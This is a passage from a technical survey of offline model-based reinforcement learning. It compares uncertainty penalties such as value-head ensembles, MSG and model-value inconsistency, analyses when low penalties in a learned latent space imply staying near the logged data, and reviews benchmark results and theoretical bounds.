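| AntMaze, play | 0.0 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| AntMaze, diverse | 0.0 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| Walk | 18.5 | 19.1 | 67.2 |
| Average over nine logs | 11.8 | 37.7 | 46.0 |

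The largest gains over TD-MPC were on the D4RL tasks and the walk. Plain TD-MPC did better on the medium-replay push log, and no method lifted the cube.

On a real robot arm, the full method reached a target in 72% of attempts, compared with 50% for TD-MPC. The difference is uncertain because each figure comes from 18 trials and two training runs, and TD-MPC's result varied by 18 points. Neither method could pick up an object. When moving a pot to a sink, the full method scored 11% and TD-MPC scored 0%.

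The reaching result depended heavily on the log, which held 100 trajectories from a noisy imitation policy and 20 exploratory ones. Without those 20, the full method, including the penalty, had a 0% success rate before finetuning, even though the imitation policy succeeded about half the time. Offline DreamerV2 had the same weakness on narrow logs.

### Results after finetuning

With further learning in the environment, the simulation average rose to 84.7 for the full method, 55.1 for TD-MPC and 48.7 for IQL. After 20 trials on the real arm, the full method succeeded in 89% of reaching attempts, 50% of picking attempts and 78% of attempts with the pot. TD-MPC succeeded in 78%, 28% and 61%, respectively.

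New data also correct overestimated values, so these gains are weaker evidence about offline pessimism. In simulated picking, both methods went from 0% to well over 50%. Feng and colleagues expected this, and they consider it an advantage that the penalty shrinks on its own as new data bring the heads into agreement.

### Separating the penalty from the value rule

The penalty acts only in the planner, so a model trained purely on the log has the same weights whatever λ is. Comparing λ = 0 with larger values therefore isolates the penalty's effect. Feng and colleagues found that a positive λ almost always did better than λ = 0, both offline and during finetuning, although a value as high as 20 could hurt finetuning.

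They also removed each component in turn and averaged the results over the four D4RL tasks. Offline performance fell when they dropped the penalty, when they kept it but let the value heads learn from unlogged actions, and when they cut the number of heads from five to two. The penalty and the value rule therefore each improve performance when the other is already in place, though the paper presents these results as curves and doesn't quantify each contribution.

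IQL has neither a planner nor a penalty, so its score roughly indicates how well the value rule works alone. It averaged 37.7, much closer to the full method's 46.0 than to TD-MPC's 11.8. Without the walking task, IQL averages 40.0 and the full method 43.4. The comparison is imperfect because IQL also lacks the latent model, but it suggests that learning values from logged actions accounts for much of the improvement over TD-MPC on these logs.

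*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) trained TD-MPC2 on D4RL logs without that rule. TD-MPC2 scored 1.3 on the hopper's medium log and 0.8 on its medium-expert log. Adding an imitation loss raised the first score to only 1.5 and left the second at 0.8. The loss may have helped so little because TD-MPC2 takes just 24 of its 512 candidate plans from the policy prior, so a prior that imitates the log has limited influence on the search.

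### TD-MPC2's penalty on 80 tasks

Hansen and colleagues tested the penalty without the IQL rule. They trained one TD-MPC2 model with 19 million parameters on 545 million transitions from 80 simulated control tasks. The log came from the training of 240 separate agents and ranged from random to expert behaviour. A single λ would be hard to choose for so many tasks, because typical values differ greatly between them, so they scaled the penalty automatically:

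u = c · mean(q₁, …, q_N) · std(q₁, …, q_N),

where q₁ to q_N are the heads' predictions and c is the same for every task. They varied only c, at planning time.

| Strength c | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 56.5 |
| 0.001 | 58.1 |
| 0.01 | 62.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.1 |

The best setting gained 5.5 points, but a penalty ten times as strong lost 12.4. The model weights were the same throughout, so this is clean evidence that a moderate penalty on value disagreement can improve planning. However, the table gives no error estimates, and Hansen and colleagues present the result as a suggestion for future work. Using a larger model helped more than adding the penalty, as TD-MPC2 with 48 million parameters scored 68.0 without one.

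With this formula, the penalty still depends on the reward scale. If a task's rewards are ten times as large, the mean and standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the penalty grows a hundredfold while the return grows tenfold. With c = 0.01, values of 10 ± 1 give a penalty of 0.1, or 1% of the mean, but values of 100 ± 10 give a penalty of 10, or 10% of the mean. If the mean were negative, the penalty would become a bonus for disagreement.

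### What the spread of value heads measures

Value heads predict returns, so the spread of their predictions does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the latent coordinates. LOMPO's penalty does not depend on it either. The spread is also unaffected by unpredictable detail unrelated to reward, such as the traffic videos that distorted Offline DreamerV2's penalty.

Random outcomes don't necessarily make the value heads disagree. If a slow push shuts the drawer half the time and the log contains thousands of such pushes, all the heads can learn the same average value, whereas MOPO's predicted spread would stay large.

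However, all the heads receive the same latent state, so their disagreement cannot reveal what the encoder has discarded. Suppose the log also contains many fast pushes, all from the front, where they work. If the encoder maps the gripper's front and side positions to the same latent state, the heads all learn to predict a high value for a fast push from either position. The penalty is then close to zero, and the planner chooses a fast push from the side, which gets no reward. Adding more heads would not help, since they would receive the same input.

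The heads can also agree because they share a target. Suppose V overestimates the value of a jammed drawer by 5. Every head that learns from transitions leading to a jammed drawer has the same error in its target, and with enough such transitions the heads converge on the same wrong value. Feng's method and TD-MPC2 both train all their heads on a common target, so the spread between heads mainly reflects how differently they extrapolate from that target and captures little of the uncertainty about the target itself.

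### Independent heads and shared targets

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies model-free methods that give every value head the same pessimistic target, computed as the mean of the heads' predictions for the next state minus their standard deviation. Shared targets can hide uncertainty, and the paper proves that, for very wide networks, they can also raise a value estimate above what it would have been without pessimism.

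A shared pessimistic target can leave some estimates too high, because a network's estimate at one point can rise when its target at another point falls. Suppose each fall of 1 in the value passed back from situation B raises the estimate at situation A by 1. The heads have a spread of 2 at B and 0.5 at A, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The shared pessimistic target lowers B by 2, so the value passed back falls by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate at A rises by 1.8. Subtracting the spread of 0.5 at A still leaves that estimate 1.3 too high.

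If each head instead trains on its own target, it carries its own error from B to A. When the errors are independent, the spread at A becomes √(0.5² + 1.8²), or about 1.87. Subtracting this spread lowers the estimate, as it always does with independent targets. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems and found that shared targets produced an accidental bonus in 221 of them.

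Using separate targets made a large difference on hard benchmarks. MSG trains separate networks with separate targets and subtracts four or eight standard deviations from their mean estimate. On AntMaze's large "play" dataset, it scored 72.6 with 64 networks and 46.8 with four, compared with 39.6 for IQL. Versions with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes, although their code differed by only two lines. On the simpler running and hopping tasks, four networks did about as well as 64. On the control tasks from RL Unplugged, MSG matched or beat MuZero Unplugged on all but the humanoid running task, with networks about a sixtieth of the size.

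Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that need less compute, including one in which the heads share every layer except the last. On AntMaze, these failed for most settings. Feng's heads are separate networks that share an encoder, so they are more independent than heads that share all but the last layer, but less independent than MSG's. Nobody has shown how much of MSG's advantage would remain in a latent model with one encoder.

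Even fully independent networks performed poorly on narrow logs, where MSG needed an extra term that lowers the value of unlogged actions, as in CQL. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that an ensemble cannot predict the values of bad actions accurately if the log contains only good ones.

### Disagreement within a single model

A model with only one value head can still produce several estimates of the same value. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, roll the model forward k steps, add up the discounted predicted rewards, and then read the value head:

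v^k(z_0) = r_1 + γr_2 + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k v(z_k).

For k = 0, this is just the value head's estimate. A correct model and value function would give the same estimate for every k, so a nonzero standard deviation across, say, k = 0 to 5 indicates an error in the model, the value function or both. The method needs no extra networks and works with models like MuZero's.

One test of the inconsistency used Muesli, an agent whose model, like MuZero's, predicts future rewards and values. The agent learned five games from Procgen, which generates many levels of each game. The inconsistency was low on training levels and higher on unseen ones. Training on more levels reduced it on unseen levels and improved the agent's scores there. In this test, the inconsistency did track how far the environment was from the training data, at least on average over whole levels.

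In a smaller test on a 5 × 5 grid, Filos and colleagues removed every transition into one corner from the training data. Inconsistency was highest around that corner. They then made movement in the grid more random and measured how often a policy that avoids inconsistency ended up in the corner. They report that the policy coped well with the added randomness. The test directly measures how close the policy stays to the data, but the model used the true grid positions and had no encoder that could merge them.

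The signal cannot detect an error that the model and value head share. In the drawer model, if the policy always pushes fast, the value head assigns an open drawer a value of 9. One step of lookahead gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and two steps give 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 9. The estimates agree, although the true return from the side is 0. This is a particular risk when the value head learns from the model's rollouts, as in Dreamer, because that training makes the two agree more whether or not the model is right.

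Filos and colleagues don't claim that their inconsistency signal is better than an explicit ensemble. They compared the two in a walking task where the agent gets no reward below a threshold and has to explore. At a threshold of 0.3, seeking inconsistency earned 1,000 points, compared with 980 for seeking disagreement between value heads and 730 for seeking disagreement between the values computed from several models. A signal that guides exploration well may also work well as a penalty, but this experiment didn't test that.

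### Reward heads instead of value heads

A planner could also penalise disagreement between reward heads. These are trained on logged rewards, so their targets don't contain errors from estimated future values. But each head predicts the reward for only one step. In the drawer example, pushing an open drawer earns 0 on that step whether or not the push works, so the reward heads would agree about the fast push while the value heads disagree. When rewards are rare, the reward heads would all predict 0 almost everywhere.

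Researchers more often combine disagreement about rewards with disagreement about next states. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes penalties from ensembles that model both. It points out that the ensemble's total variance mixes uncertainty from lack of data with the randomness of the world, because it includes the randomness within each model as well as the differences between models. Reward heads that predict only the average reward would avoid this mixing, but would still share any error in the encoder.

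### Where to apply the penalty, and how strongly

*EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which learns online, uses an uncertainty penalty only when it recomputes plans for stored data, as in Reanalyse. Also applying the penalty while acting did not improve performance on four simulated humanoid tasks. Online agents need to explore and can correct their mistakes, so this result does not contradict the gains that Feng and colleagues found offline.

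Another option is to make the value function itself pessimistic. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the value head with CQL and then plans as TD-MPC2 does. Adding these conservative values to the predicted rewards helped most when the planning horizon was only a few steps, where the final value makes up most of a plan's score.

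The best penalty strength also depends on the task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with different balances between predicted return and uncertainty, using the uncertainty of an environment model rather than of value heads. The most pessimistic policy achieved the highest return when the online task matched the logged data, but the most optimistic one did when the researchers changed the dynamics and the reward. A penalty inside the planner is easier to adjust because changing λ requires no retraining, though finding the best λ still takes trials in the environment. Feng and colleagues found that the best λ differed between tasks and between offline and online use.

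## Whether a low penalty in latent space implies staying near the data

Value heads can agree because the log covers a situation well, or because their shared input hides what is new about it. The same doubt applies to every penalty computed on latent states. Suppose a policy collects very little penalty in latent rollouts. To conclude that it will stay near the data in the world, one needs four premises:

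1. The latent state is Markov, so the latent state and the action together determine the odds of what comes next.
2. The penalty is at least as large as the harm that the model's errors can do.
3. The encoder never maps a situation that the log covers and one that it doesn't cover to the same latent state. The usual name for such a merger is aliasing.
4. The reward head is right wherever the policy goes.

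Researchers developed most of the theory behind these methods to provide guarantees about return, and such guarantees can hold under some kinds of aliasing that would invalidate a guarantee of staying close to the data.

### Whether the latent state is Markov

Rafailov and colleagues assume this outright for LOMPO, so their theorem applies to the robot only if a true latent process exists.

The small drawer world shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the gripper is outside the camera's view, so no image shows whether it is in front of the drawer or at its side. Each logged trajectory contains one fast push. Half of these pushes are from the front, where fast pushes always shut the drawer, and half are from the side, where they never do. A model with the two states "open" and "shut" learns that a fast push shuts the drawer half the time. With enough trajectories, all members of an ensemble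 agree on this figure.

At γ = 0.9, the model values an open drawer at 8.18 under the policy "always push fast", because it treats each push as an independent chance of success. In reality, every later push has the same result as the first. The drawer is worth 9 if the gripper is in front and 0 if it is at the side, for an average of 4.5. The model's estimate is nearly twice the true value, yet the disagreement penalty is close to zero. The penalty also fails to register that the policy leaves the data, since the log contains no second push after a failed one.

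Admissibility isn't well defined here. The true chance of success is one half before the first push and zero after a failure, so there is no single true distribution to measure the model's error against. A recurrent encoder could solve the problem by storing the failed push in its state, but it wouldn't learn to do so from this log, because no trajectory continues after the first push.

### Whether the penalty bounds the model's error

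The bound based on total variation is useless for many latent models. MuZero and TD-MPC predict a single latent vector, so, as with the gripper positions a tenth of a millimetre apart, the slightest error gives a total variation distance of 1. LOMPO's predictions are probability distributions that can overlap, so they avoid this extreme. (Even the constant needs care. Yu and colleagues define total variation both through events and through bounded functions, and the two definitions differ by a factor of two. With the event-based definition, the penalty has to double if rewards can be as low as −r_max.)

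A smoother distance gives a more useful bound. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, analyse latent models trained to predict the reward and the next latent state. Let L_R be the model's largest reward error over all states and actions. Let L_P be the largest Wasserstein distance between its prediction of the next latent state and the encoder's actual next output. For two single points, the Wasserstein distance is just the distance between them. If the latent model's value function changes by at most K per unit of latent distance, then for a policy that acts on the latent state,

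|Q(s, a) − Q̄(h(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ),

where h is the encoder, Q is the true value of an action and Q̄ is its value in the latent model. Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, both errors are at most 0.01 and K is 10. The value error is then at most 10.9, when the largest possible return is 100. The bound based on total variation would give no information for the same model.

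The smoothness constant K has a price. Gelada and colleagues show that the optimal policy in the latent model has

K = K_R / (1 − γ K_P),

where K_R and K_P limit how fast the predicted reward and the predicted next latent state change with the present one. K_P must be below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, this means that two nearby latent states may move apart by at most about 1% per step, which Gelada and colleagues call a relatively strong assumption. A gripper that either hooks the drawer's handle or slips past it by a millimetre violates the condition, unless the encoder already places the two cases far apart.

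Unlike the Wasserstein version of MOPO's bound, this bound needs only the latent model's own value function to be smooth, which one can probe in the trained network. However, L_R and L_P are maxima over all states and actions, including those missing from the log. Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that data from many regions are often unavailable, so they also prove a version with average errors. This version averages over the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits, whereas a log supplies the average for the behaviour policy. The bound is therefore hardest to check for a policy that has moved away from the data.

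### An accurate model needs no penalty

Even if a penalty bounded the model's error everywhere, a low penalty would show only that the model is accurate along the policy's path, not that the path is near the data.

The identity behind MOPO's lower bound makes the difference precise. For a policy with true value function V, define

G(s, a) = E_model[V(s′)] − E_world[V(s′)].

The gap between predicted and true return is γ times the discounted sum of G over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, so a penalty of γ|G| would guarantee the lower bound. G is zero wherever the model gets the expected value of the next state right, even if it gets everything else about that state wrong. For a perfect simulator, G is zero everywhere, including where there is no logged data. Yu and colleagues regard this as the ideal case, because with a perfect model and no penalty their method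 recovers the optimal policy, whether or not that policy stays near the data.

A low penalty implies closeness to the data only if the penalty is large wherever the log has little data. Admissibility doesn't require this. It sets a minimum penalty only where the model is wrong, so the penalty can be low where data are scarce if the model happens to be right there. Ensemble disagreement comes closer to meeting the requirement because it tends to grow where data are scarce, but it can only respond to scarcity that is visible in the latent state.

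### Encoding can only shrink the distance to the data

Let P be the distribution of situations that the policy visits in the world, and Q the distribution of situations in the log. Their total variation distance D(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of situations. The encoder h maps P and Q to distributions over latent states, hP and hQ.

Take any set B of latent states, and let h⁻¹(B) be the set of all situations that the encoder maps into B. The policy's latent state falls in B exactly when its situation falls in h⁻¹(B), and the same is true of the log. So

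|hP(B) − hQ(B)| = |P(h⁻¹(B)) − Q(h⁻¹(B))| ≤ D(P, Q).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on B, so the inequality also holds for the B with the largest gap:

D(hP, hQ) ≤ D(P, Q).

This is the data-processing inequality for total variation. It applies to recurrent encoders if "situation" means the whole history of observations and actions. It also applies to encoders with random outputs, because we can count the random draw as part of the situation, and the draw works the same way for the policy and the log. The inequality still holds if we attach the action to both the situation and the latent state.

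The policy and the log are at least as far apart in the world as they are in latent space, so they can be close together in latent space and still be far apart in the world. The two distances are equal only when the encoder preserves the distinction that best separates the policy's situations from the logged ones.

The result applies to any bounded penalty that depends only on the latent state and the action. If a penalty u(z, a) lies between 0 and u_max, its average over the policy's encoded situations and actions differs from its average over the logged data by at most u_max times the latent distance. When that distance is zero, the two averages are equal, whether u is LOMPO's variance of log-likelihoods, a spread of logits or a spread of value heads.

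The inequality doesn't hold for Wasserstein distance, because an encoder can stretch small differences into large ones. But if the encoder maps two situations to the same latent state, the distance between them in latent space is zero under any metric.

### A cable in the wrong half of the room

Suppose a robot drives around a room where a loose cable sometimes lies on the floor. In the log, the cable appears only in the left half of the room, and driving near it never affected the reward. A new policy visits each position as often as the robot did in the log, but in an order that drags the cable into the right half.

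| Situation | Share of the log | Share of the policy's time |
|---|---|---|
| Left half, cable present | 20% | 20% |
| Left half, no cable | 20% | 20% |
| Right half, cable present | 0% | 60% |
| Right half, no cable | 60% | 0% |

Under the policy, the robot spends 60% of its time in a situation that never occurs in the log, so the distance in the world is 0.6. If the latent state holds only the robot's position, the latent distance is 0, because the robot is on the left 40% of the time and on the right 60% of the time in both the policy and the log, with the same distribution inside each half.

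Suppose the planner considers an action that appears often in the log at this position, and five value heads estimate its return as 8.9, 9.0, 9.1, 9.0 and 9.0. Their standard deviation is about 0.06, so the penalty is small. If the cable is harmless in the right half too, the true value is 9 and the small penalty is appropriate. If the cable catches in the robot's wheels there, the true value might be 2. The heads produce the same five estimates in both cases because they receive the same input.

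A larger λ would not fix this. Lowering the estimate from 9 to 2 would require a λ of about 110. The same deduction of 7 would then apply in the right half without the cable, which makes up most of the log.

Whether an encoder represents the cable depends on how it was trained. Value-only training does not require it to, because the cable never affected the reward or return in the log. A self-predictive latent can also omit the cable if it doesn't help predict the features already in the latent. A reconstruction-trained latent is likely to keep the cable if the cable fills enough of the image. The latent distance can then be as large as 0.6, and a penalty could reflect the difference.

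The penalty can fail even when the encoder keeps information about the cable and so separates the two situations. A value head might learn to add an effect of position to an effect of the cable. The cable made no difference in the left half, so every head could learn a cable effect of zero and apply it in the right half too. All five would again predict about 9 because they extrapolate in the same way.

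### Features that never appear in the log

Reconstruction offers less protection against something absent from every logged image, such as a glass panel. The reconstruction loss is an average over logged images, so it doesn't constrain how the encoder treats the panel. Any trained encoder could be changed to give an image with the panel the same latent state as that image without it, and the training loss would stay exactly the same.

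Training could produce either of the two, depending on the network's design and the optimisation. A real encoder may well respond to the panel, since an unfamiliar object changes many pixels. But the response could be small, or could move the latent state into another region that the log covers well. Self-predictive and value-only latents have the same weakness, because their losses are also averages over the log.

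Gelada and colleagues identify the merging of states with different values as a clear failure of a representation. Their theorem rules it out when the reward and transition errors are zero over all states and actions. More generally, for two situations s₁ and s₂ and a policy that acts on the latent state,

|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K · d(h(s₁), h(s₂)) + 2(L_R + γ K L_P)/(1 − γ),

where d is the distance in latent space. If the encoder merges the right half with and without the cable, d is zero. With true values of 9 and 2 and γ = 0.9, the inequality requires L_R + γ K L_P to be at least 0.35. So the latent model must be wrong by a substantial amount somewhere in the world. But its average error on the log can still be zero, because the log doesn't contain the place where the model is wrong.

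### Whether the reward head is right off the data

The basic MOPO bound assumes the reward is known. Yu and colleagues suggest extending it to learned rewards by treating the reward as part of the next state, so that the penalty also covers the reward head's errors.

These errors can add up quickly. If the reward head overestimates the reward by 0.5 in a pose that the robot can hold indefinitely, then at γ = 0.99 the predicted return is 50 too high. An optimiser will favour such poses. The real robot arm showed a mild form of this when it sometimes stopped with the drawer slightly open, probably because a classifier scored the drawer as closed. In the cable example, a reward head that receives only the position predicts the ordinary reward for the right half whatever the cable does there, and an ensemble of such heads would agree on that prediction.

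The reward function may also omit something that people care about. The simulated kitchen robot that hit the light switch with its head could still earn the reward. Perfect reward prediction would not have prevented this, but staying near the logged demonstrations would have, because the demonstrators used the gripper. The main reason to want plans that stay near the data, as well as a high return, is that logged behaviour often reflects requirements that nobody wrote into the reward.

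### The case for merging situations

Defenders of reward-shaped latents can reply that the encoder is meant to merge different inputs. A robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, because shadows move and objects shift by a few pixels. If every such difference counted, almost every new image would lie outside the support of the data. Any usable notion of "near the data" has to ignore some differences, and it seems reasonable to ignore the ones that don't affect the outcome.

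Merging observations that differ only in irrelevant details also lets the model learn more from the same log. Suppose a robot can be in 100 positions, in front of any of 1,000 irrelevant backgrounds. A log of 100,000 transitions contains each combination once on average. An encoder that ignores the background has an average of 1,000 transitions for each position, and averaging over them makes the random error about 32 times smaller than with a single transition. A penalty that counted each background separately would penalize the robot for entering a familiar position against an unfamiliar background.

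If the merged situations have the same reward and the same future, merging them does not reduce the return. The strongest support for this is the proof by Grimm and colleagues that a model with the right value for every policy is sufficient for optimal planning. In the cable example, if the cable is harmless everywhere, the planner is right to ignore it. A planner required to stay within 0.1 of the log in the world would reject a good policy.

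This is a good argument about the return, but its conditions are hard to establish from a log, which mainly gives information about the behaviour policy. In the small drawer world, the front and side positions had equal values for slow pushes and very different values for fast ones. The encoder learns from the log that a difference didn't matter for the operators' actions, but the planner then makes the stronger assumption that the difference won't matter for its own.

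The argument is also only about the return. It gives no reason to think the policy stays near the data, and its defenders don't need to claim that it does.

### Guarantees for penalties on learned features

Theory shows that a penalty on learned features can protect the return under the right conditions. Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, study environments whose transition rule has the form

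T(s′ | s, a) = μ(s′)ᵀ φ(s, a).

Here φ and μ are unknown functions that output vectors of length d. In one version of this model, φ(s, a) gives the probabilities of d hidden categories, and the distribution of the next state depends only on the category.

Their offline algorithm, REP-LCB, first fits φ and μ to the log by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the pair that makes the logged next states most probable. It then computes the matrix

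Σ = Σ_log φ̂(s, a) φ̂(s, a)ᵀ + ηI,

where φ̂ is the learned feature vector, the sum runs over the logged state-action pairs and the small constant η keeps the matrix invertible. The penalty is

u(s, a) = min( α √( φ̂(s, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̂(s, a) ), 2 ),

with α set by the theory. Finally, the algorithm finds the best policy in the learned model with the reward r − u.

The penalty is easiest to interpret when each state-action pair belongs to exactly one category. It is then α/√(N + η), capped at 2, where N is the number of logged pairs in the pair's category. All pairs with the same learned feature therefore share one count.

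With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's return falls short of the return of any other policy π by at most

c √( d⁴ ω² C_π log(|M|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ n) ),

where c is a constant, n is the number of logged transitions, |M| is the number of candidate models and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The factor ω is the largest value of 1/π_b(a | s), where π_b is the behaviour policy, so it is large if the behaviour policy rarely takes some action. C_π measures how well the log covers π in the true features. To compute it, one compares how strongly π and the log use each direction in feature space, and takes the largest ratio.

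C_π is never larger than the largest ratio of visit probabilities and can be much smaller. Suppose that from any state, action A leads to one place, action B leads to another, and action C leads to either with equal probability, so the features of C are the average of those of A and B. The log contains A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, while the policy always takes C. The policy therefore takes C ten times as often as it appears in the log, and its total variation distance from the log is 0.9. But C_π is 1, the value for a policy that matches the log exactly. The effects of C can be worked out from the log's data on A and B. The theorem supports the defenders' claim about coverage, but it also shows that a policy can be fully covered in feature space while behaving very differently from the log.

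#### What the theorem assumes

The set of candidate models must contain the true one (realisability). The reward is known, and the actions are discrete. The factor ω must be finite, so the behaviour policy must give every action nonzero probability in every state.

Uehara and colleagues call this last condition mild, since it doesn't involve the transition rule. But it rules out the cable example in its exact form. If some sequence of actions drags the cable to the right, a behaviour policy that sometimes takes each action will eventually produce that sequence, as long as the log starts from the same initial states. This may take a very long time, since with four equally likely actions, a particular sequence of ten appears about once in a million attempts. If the operator never pushes fast, ω is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

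The bound is also far too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee. If we set d = 10, ω = 4, C_π = 1 and γ = 0.99, and ignore the constant and the logarithm, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ transitions, whereas most logs in V-D4RL have 100,000. The theorem identifies which quantities matter but is of little use for judging whether a particular log is large enough.

If the true features were known, the penalty could bound the model's error at each state and action separately, but with learned features it can't, because the learned and true models don't share a representation. Uehara and colleagues prove only that, averaged over the initial states, the penalised return is almost a lower bound on the true return, with a slack that shrinks as n grows. A low penalty at one state and action therefore doesn't show that the model is accurate there.

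#### Why reward-shaped latents fall outside it

REP-LCB learns its features by predicting the whole next state. If a cable in the left half is still there one step later, features that omit it predict the next state badly, so maximum likelihood favours features that include it. REP-LCB's features are therefore closer to a latent trained by reconstruction than to one trained only to predict value.

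A value-trained model would usually violate realisability, because value equivalence doesn't require the true transitions. Uehara and colleagues also cite earlier results showing that a learner may need exponentially many samples even when it is given features that represent the optimal policy or the optimal values exactly in linear form. They conclude that efficient learning requires features that carry more information about the environment than this.

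Steier warns against applying bounds for linear models to arbitrary features from a deep network, because this violates realisability and can create false confidence. He suggests fitting linear value functions to data from a random policy and checking the Bellman error on held-out data. If the error grows with the planning horizon, the features are inadequate. An offline agent can run this test only if its log contains suitable random behaviour. Steier also lists offline learning with an imperfect model class as an open problem, because the model class, the limited sample and the limited coverage all contribute to the error, and no tractable algorithm has a sharp guarantee for the combination.

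#### Keeping every model that fits

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) proposes CPPO, which deals with ambiguity more directly. The algorithm keeps every candidate model that fits the log well enough and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across them. The learned policy is again guaranteed to compete with any policy that the log covers, even if the log doesn't cover everything that other policies might do. This guarantee extends to low-rank environments with unknown features.

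In the cable room, two models fit the log equally well. In one, the cable is harmless on the right, and in the other, it jams the wheels there. If both are among the candidates, CPPO keeps both and evaluates the dragging policy under the worse one, so its estimate is 2 instead of 9. An ensemble that shares a position-only encoder cannot do this, because no member can represent a cable that matters only on the right.

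Uehara and colleagues point out that searching over all models consistent with a log is computationally inefficient, which is why REP-LCB fits one model and uses a penalty. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that realisability is usually considered a stronger assumption for a transition model than for a value function. But they avoid another assumption that many model-free proofs need, that a Bellman update of any function in the chosen class stays in the class. Enlarging a class can break this property but not realisability.

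### Return guarantees and closeness guarantees

The two guarantees need different versions of the four premises:

| | To guarantee the return | To guarantee closeness in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Markov latent state | Needed | Needed if latent rollouts are the only evidence of where the policy will go |
| Penalty | At least as large as the harm from model error | Large wherever the log is thin, even if the model is accurate there |
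| Merged situations | Must have the same rewards and the same future under every action the planner may take | Must not combine covered and uncovered situations |
| Reward head | Must be right wherever the policy goes | Need not be right |

Gelada and colleagues connect their bounds to bisimulation, the condition on merging states that preserves the return. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. An encoder that merges only bisimilar states produces a Markov latent and loses no return, but it can still merge a logged situation with one that no operator ever encountered.

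Staying close to the data in the world itself would protect more generally. Suppose the total variation distance between the policy's visits and the log's is at most 0.05, with later steps discounted as in the return. Then the share of time the policy spends in any kind of situation differs from the log's by at most 5 percentage points. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, its true return is at most 5 below that of the behaviour policy, whatever the reward head predicts. The same percentage-point limit applies to collisions, damage and anything else that people forgot to include in the reward.

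Closeness in latent space gives the same protection only for quantities that depend only on the latent state and the action. If the true reward is such a quantity, a policy that stays close to the logged data in latent space keeps about the same return as the behaviour policy. But if the encoder leaves out a cable in the room, the robot can drag that cable around more often than it did under the behaviour policy, even though the new policy stays close to the data in latent space.

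## Measuring distance from the data in a latent space

Theory shows that an encoder can hide a policy's departure from the logged data. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained encoders do this and how well penalties detect the departures that remain visible. The most careful measurements come from models that predict a simulator's true state without an encoder, so they show what a penalty can detect when nothing is hidden.

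### How well penalties track the model's error

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares six penalties on D4RL logs for the running cheetah and the hopping robot. Its models receive low-dimensional states such as joint angles and velocities, not images or latents. The simulator is deterministic, so the paper measures a model's error on a transition as the squared distance between the predicted and true next states.

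In one test, the researchers trained an ensemble on one log and computed its penalties on other logs of the same robot, collected with different policies. A harder test used the transitions that a policy reaches when it exploits the model. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and kept the five whose predicted return most exceeded their true return. They recorded the penalty at every step of these policies' rollouts, then set the simulator to each imagined state, applied the same action and compared the result with the model's prediction.

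The table gives rank correlations for four of the penalties. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks the transitions in exactly the order of their errors, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Penalty | Cheetah, other logs | Hopper, other logs | Cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
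| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods (LOMPO) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The ensemble's standard deviation, which combines each member's own predicted spread with the differences between members, did best. But on the cheetah, every penalty tracked the error less well once a policy had exploited the model, which is when a penalty matters most. LOMPO's penalty did badly in three of the four columns. Lu and colleagues point out that likelihoods are very sensitive and that the penalty was designed for a latent model with better-behaved dynamics, so these figures may not apply to LOMPO itself.

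The researchers then ran MOPO with the ensemble's standard deviation, rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most 5, and a single setting for all tasks. The average D4RL score rose from 34.2 to 49.0. Better calibration may not fully explain the increase, because longer rollouts also reduce the fault that Sims and colleagues found, in which the policy seeks out states it can reach only at the last imagined step.

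### Error and distance come apart

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties detect distance from the data, defined as the Euclidean distance from an imagined state and action to the nearest pair in the log. For both error and distance, they labelled the largest values as events and measured how well each penalty identified them. The score below is the probability that the penalty is higher for a randomly chosen event than for a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing would score 0.5.

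| Penalty | Largest 10% of errors | Largest 10% of distances | Largest 1% of errors | Largest 1% of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| MOReL | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| LOMPO | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Most penalties detect model error better than they detect distance from the data, although the gap is small for the most extreme cases. Only LOMPO's penalty detects distance better than error, and it does worse at both than the ensemble's standard deviation.

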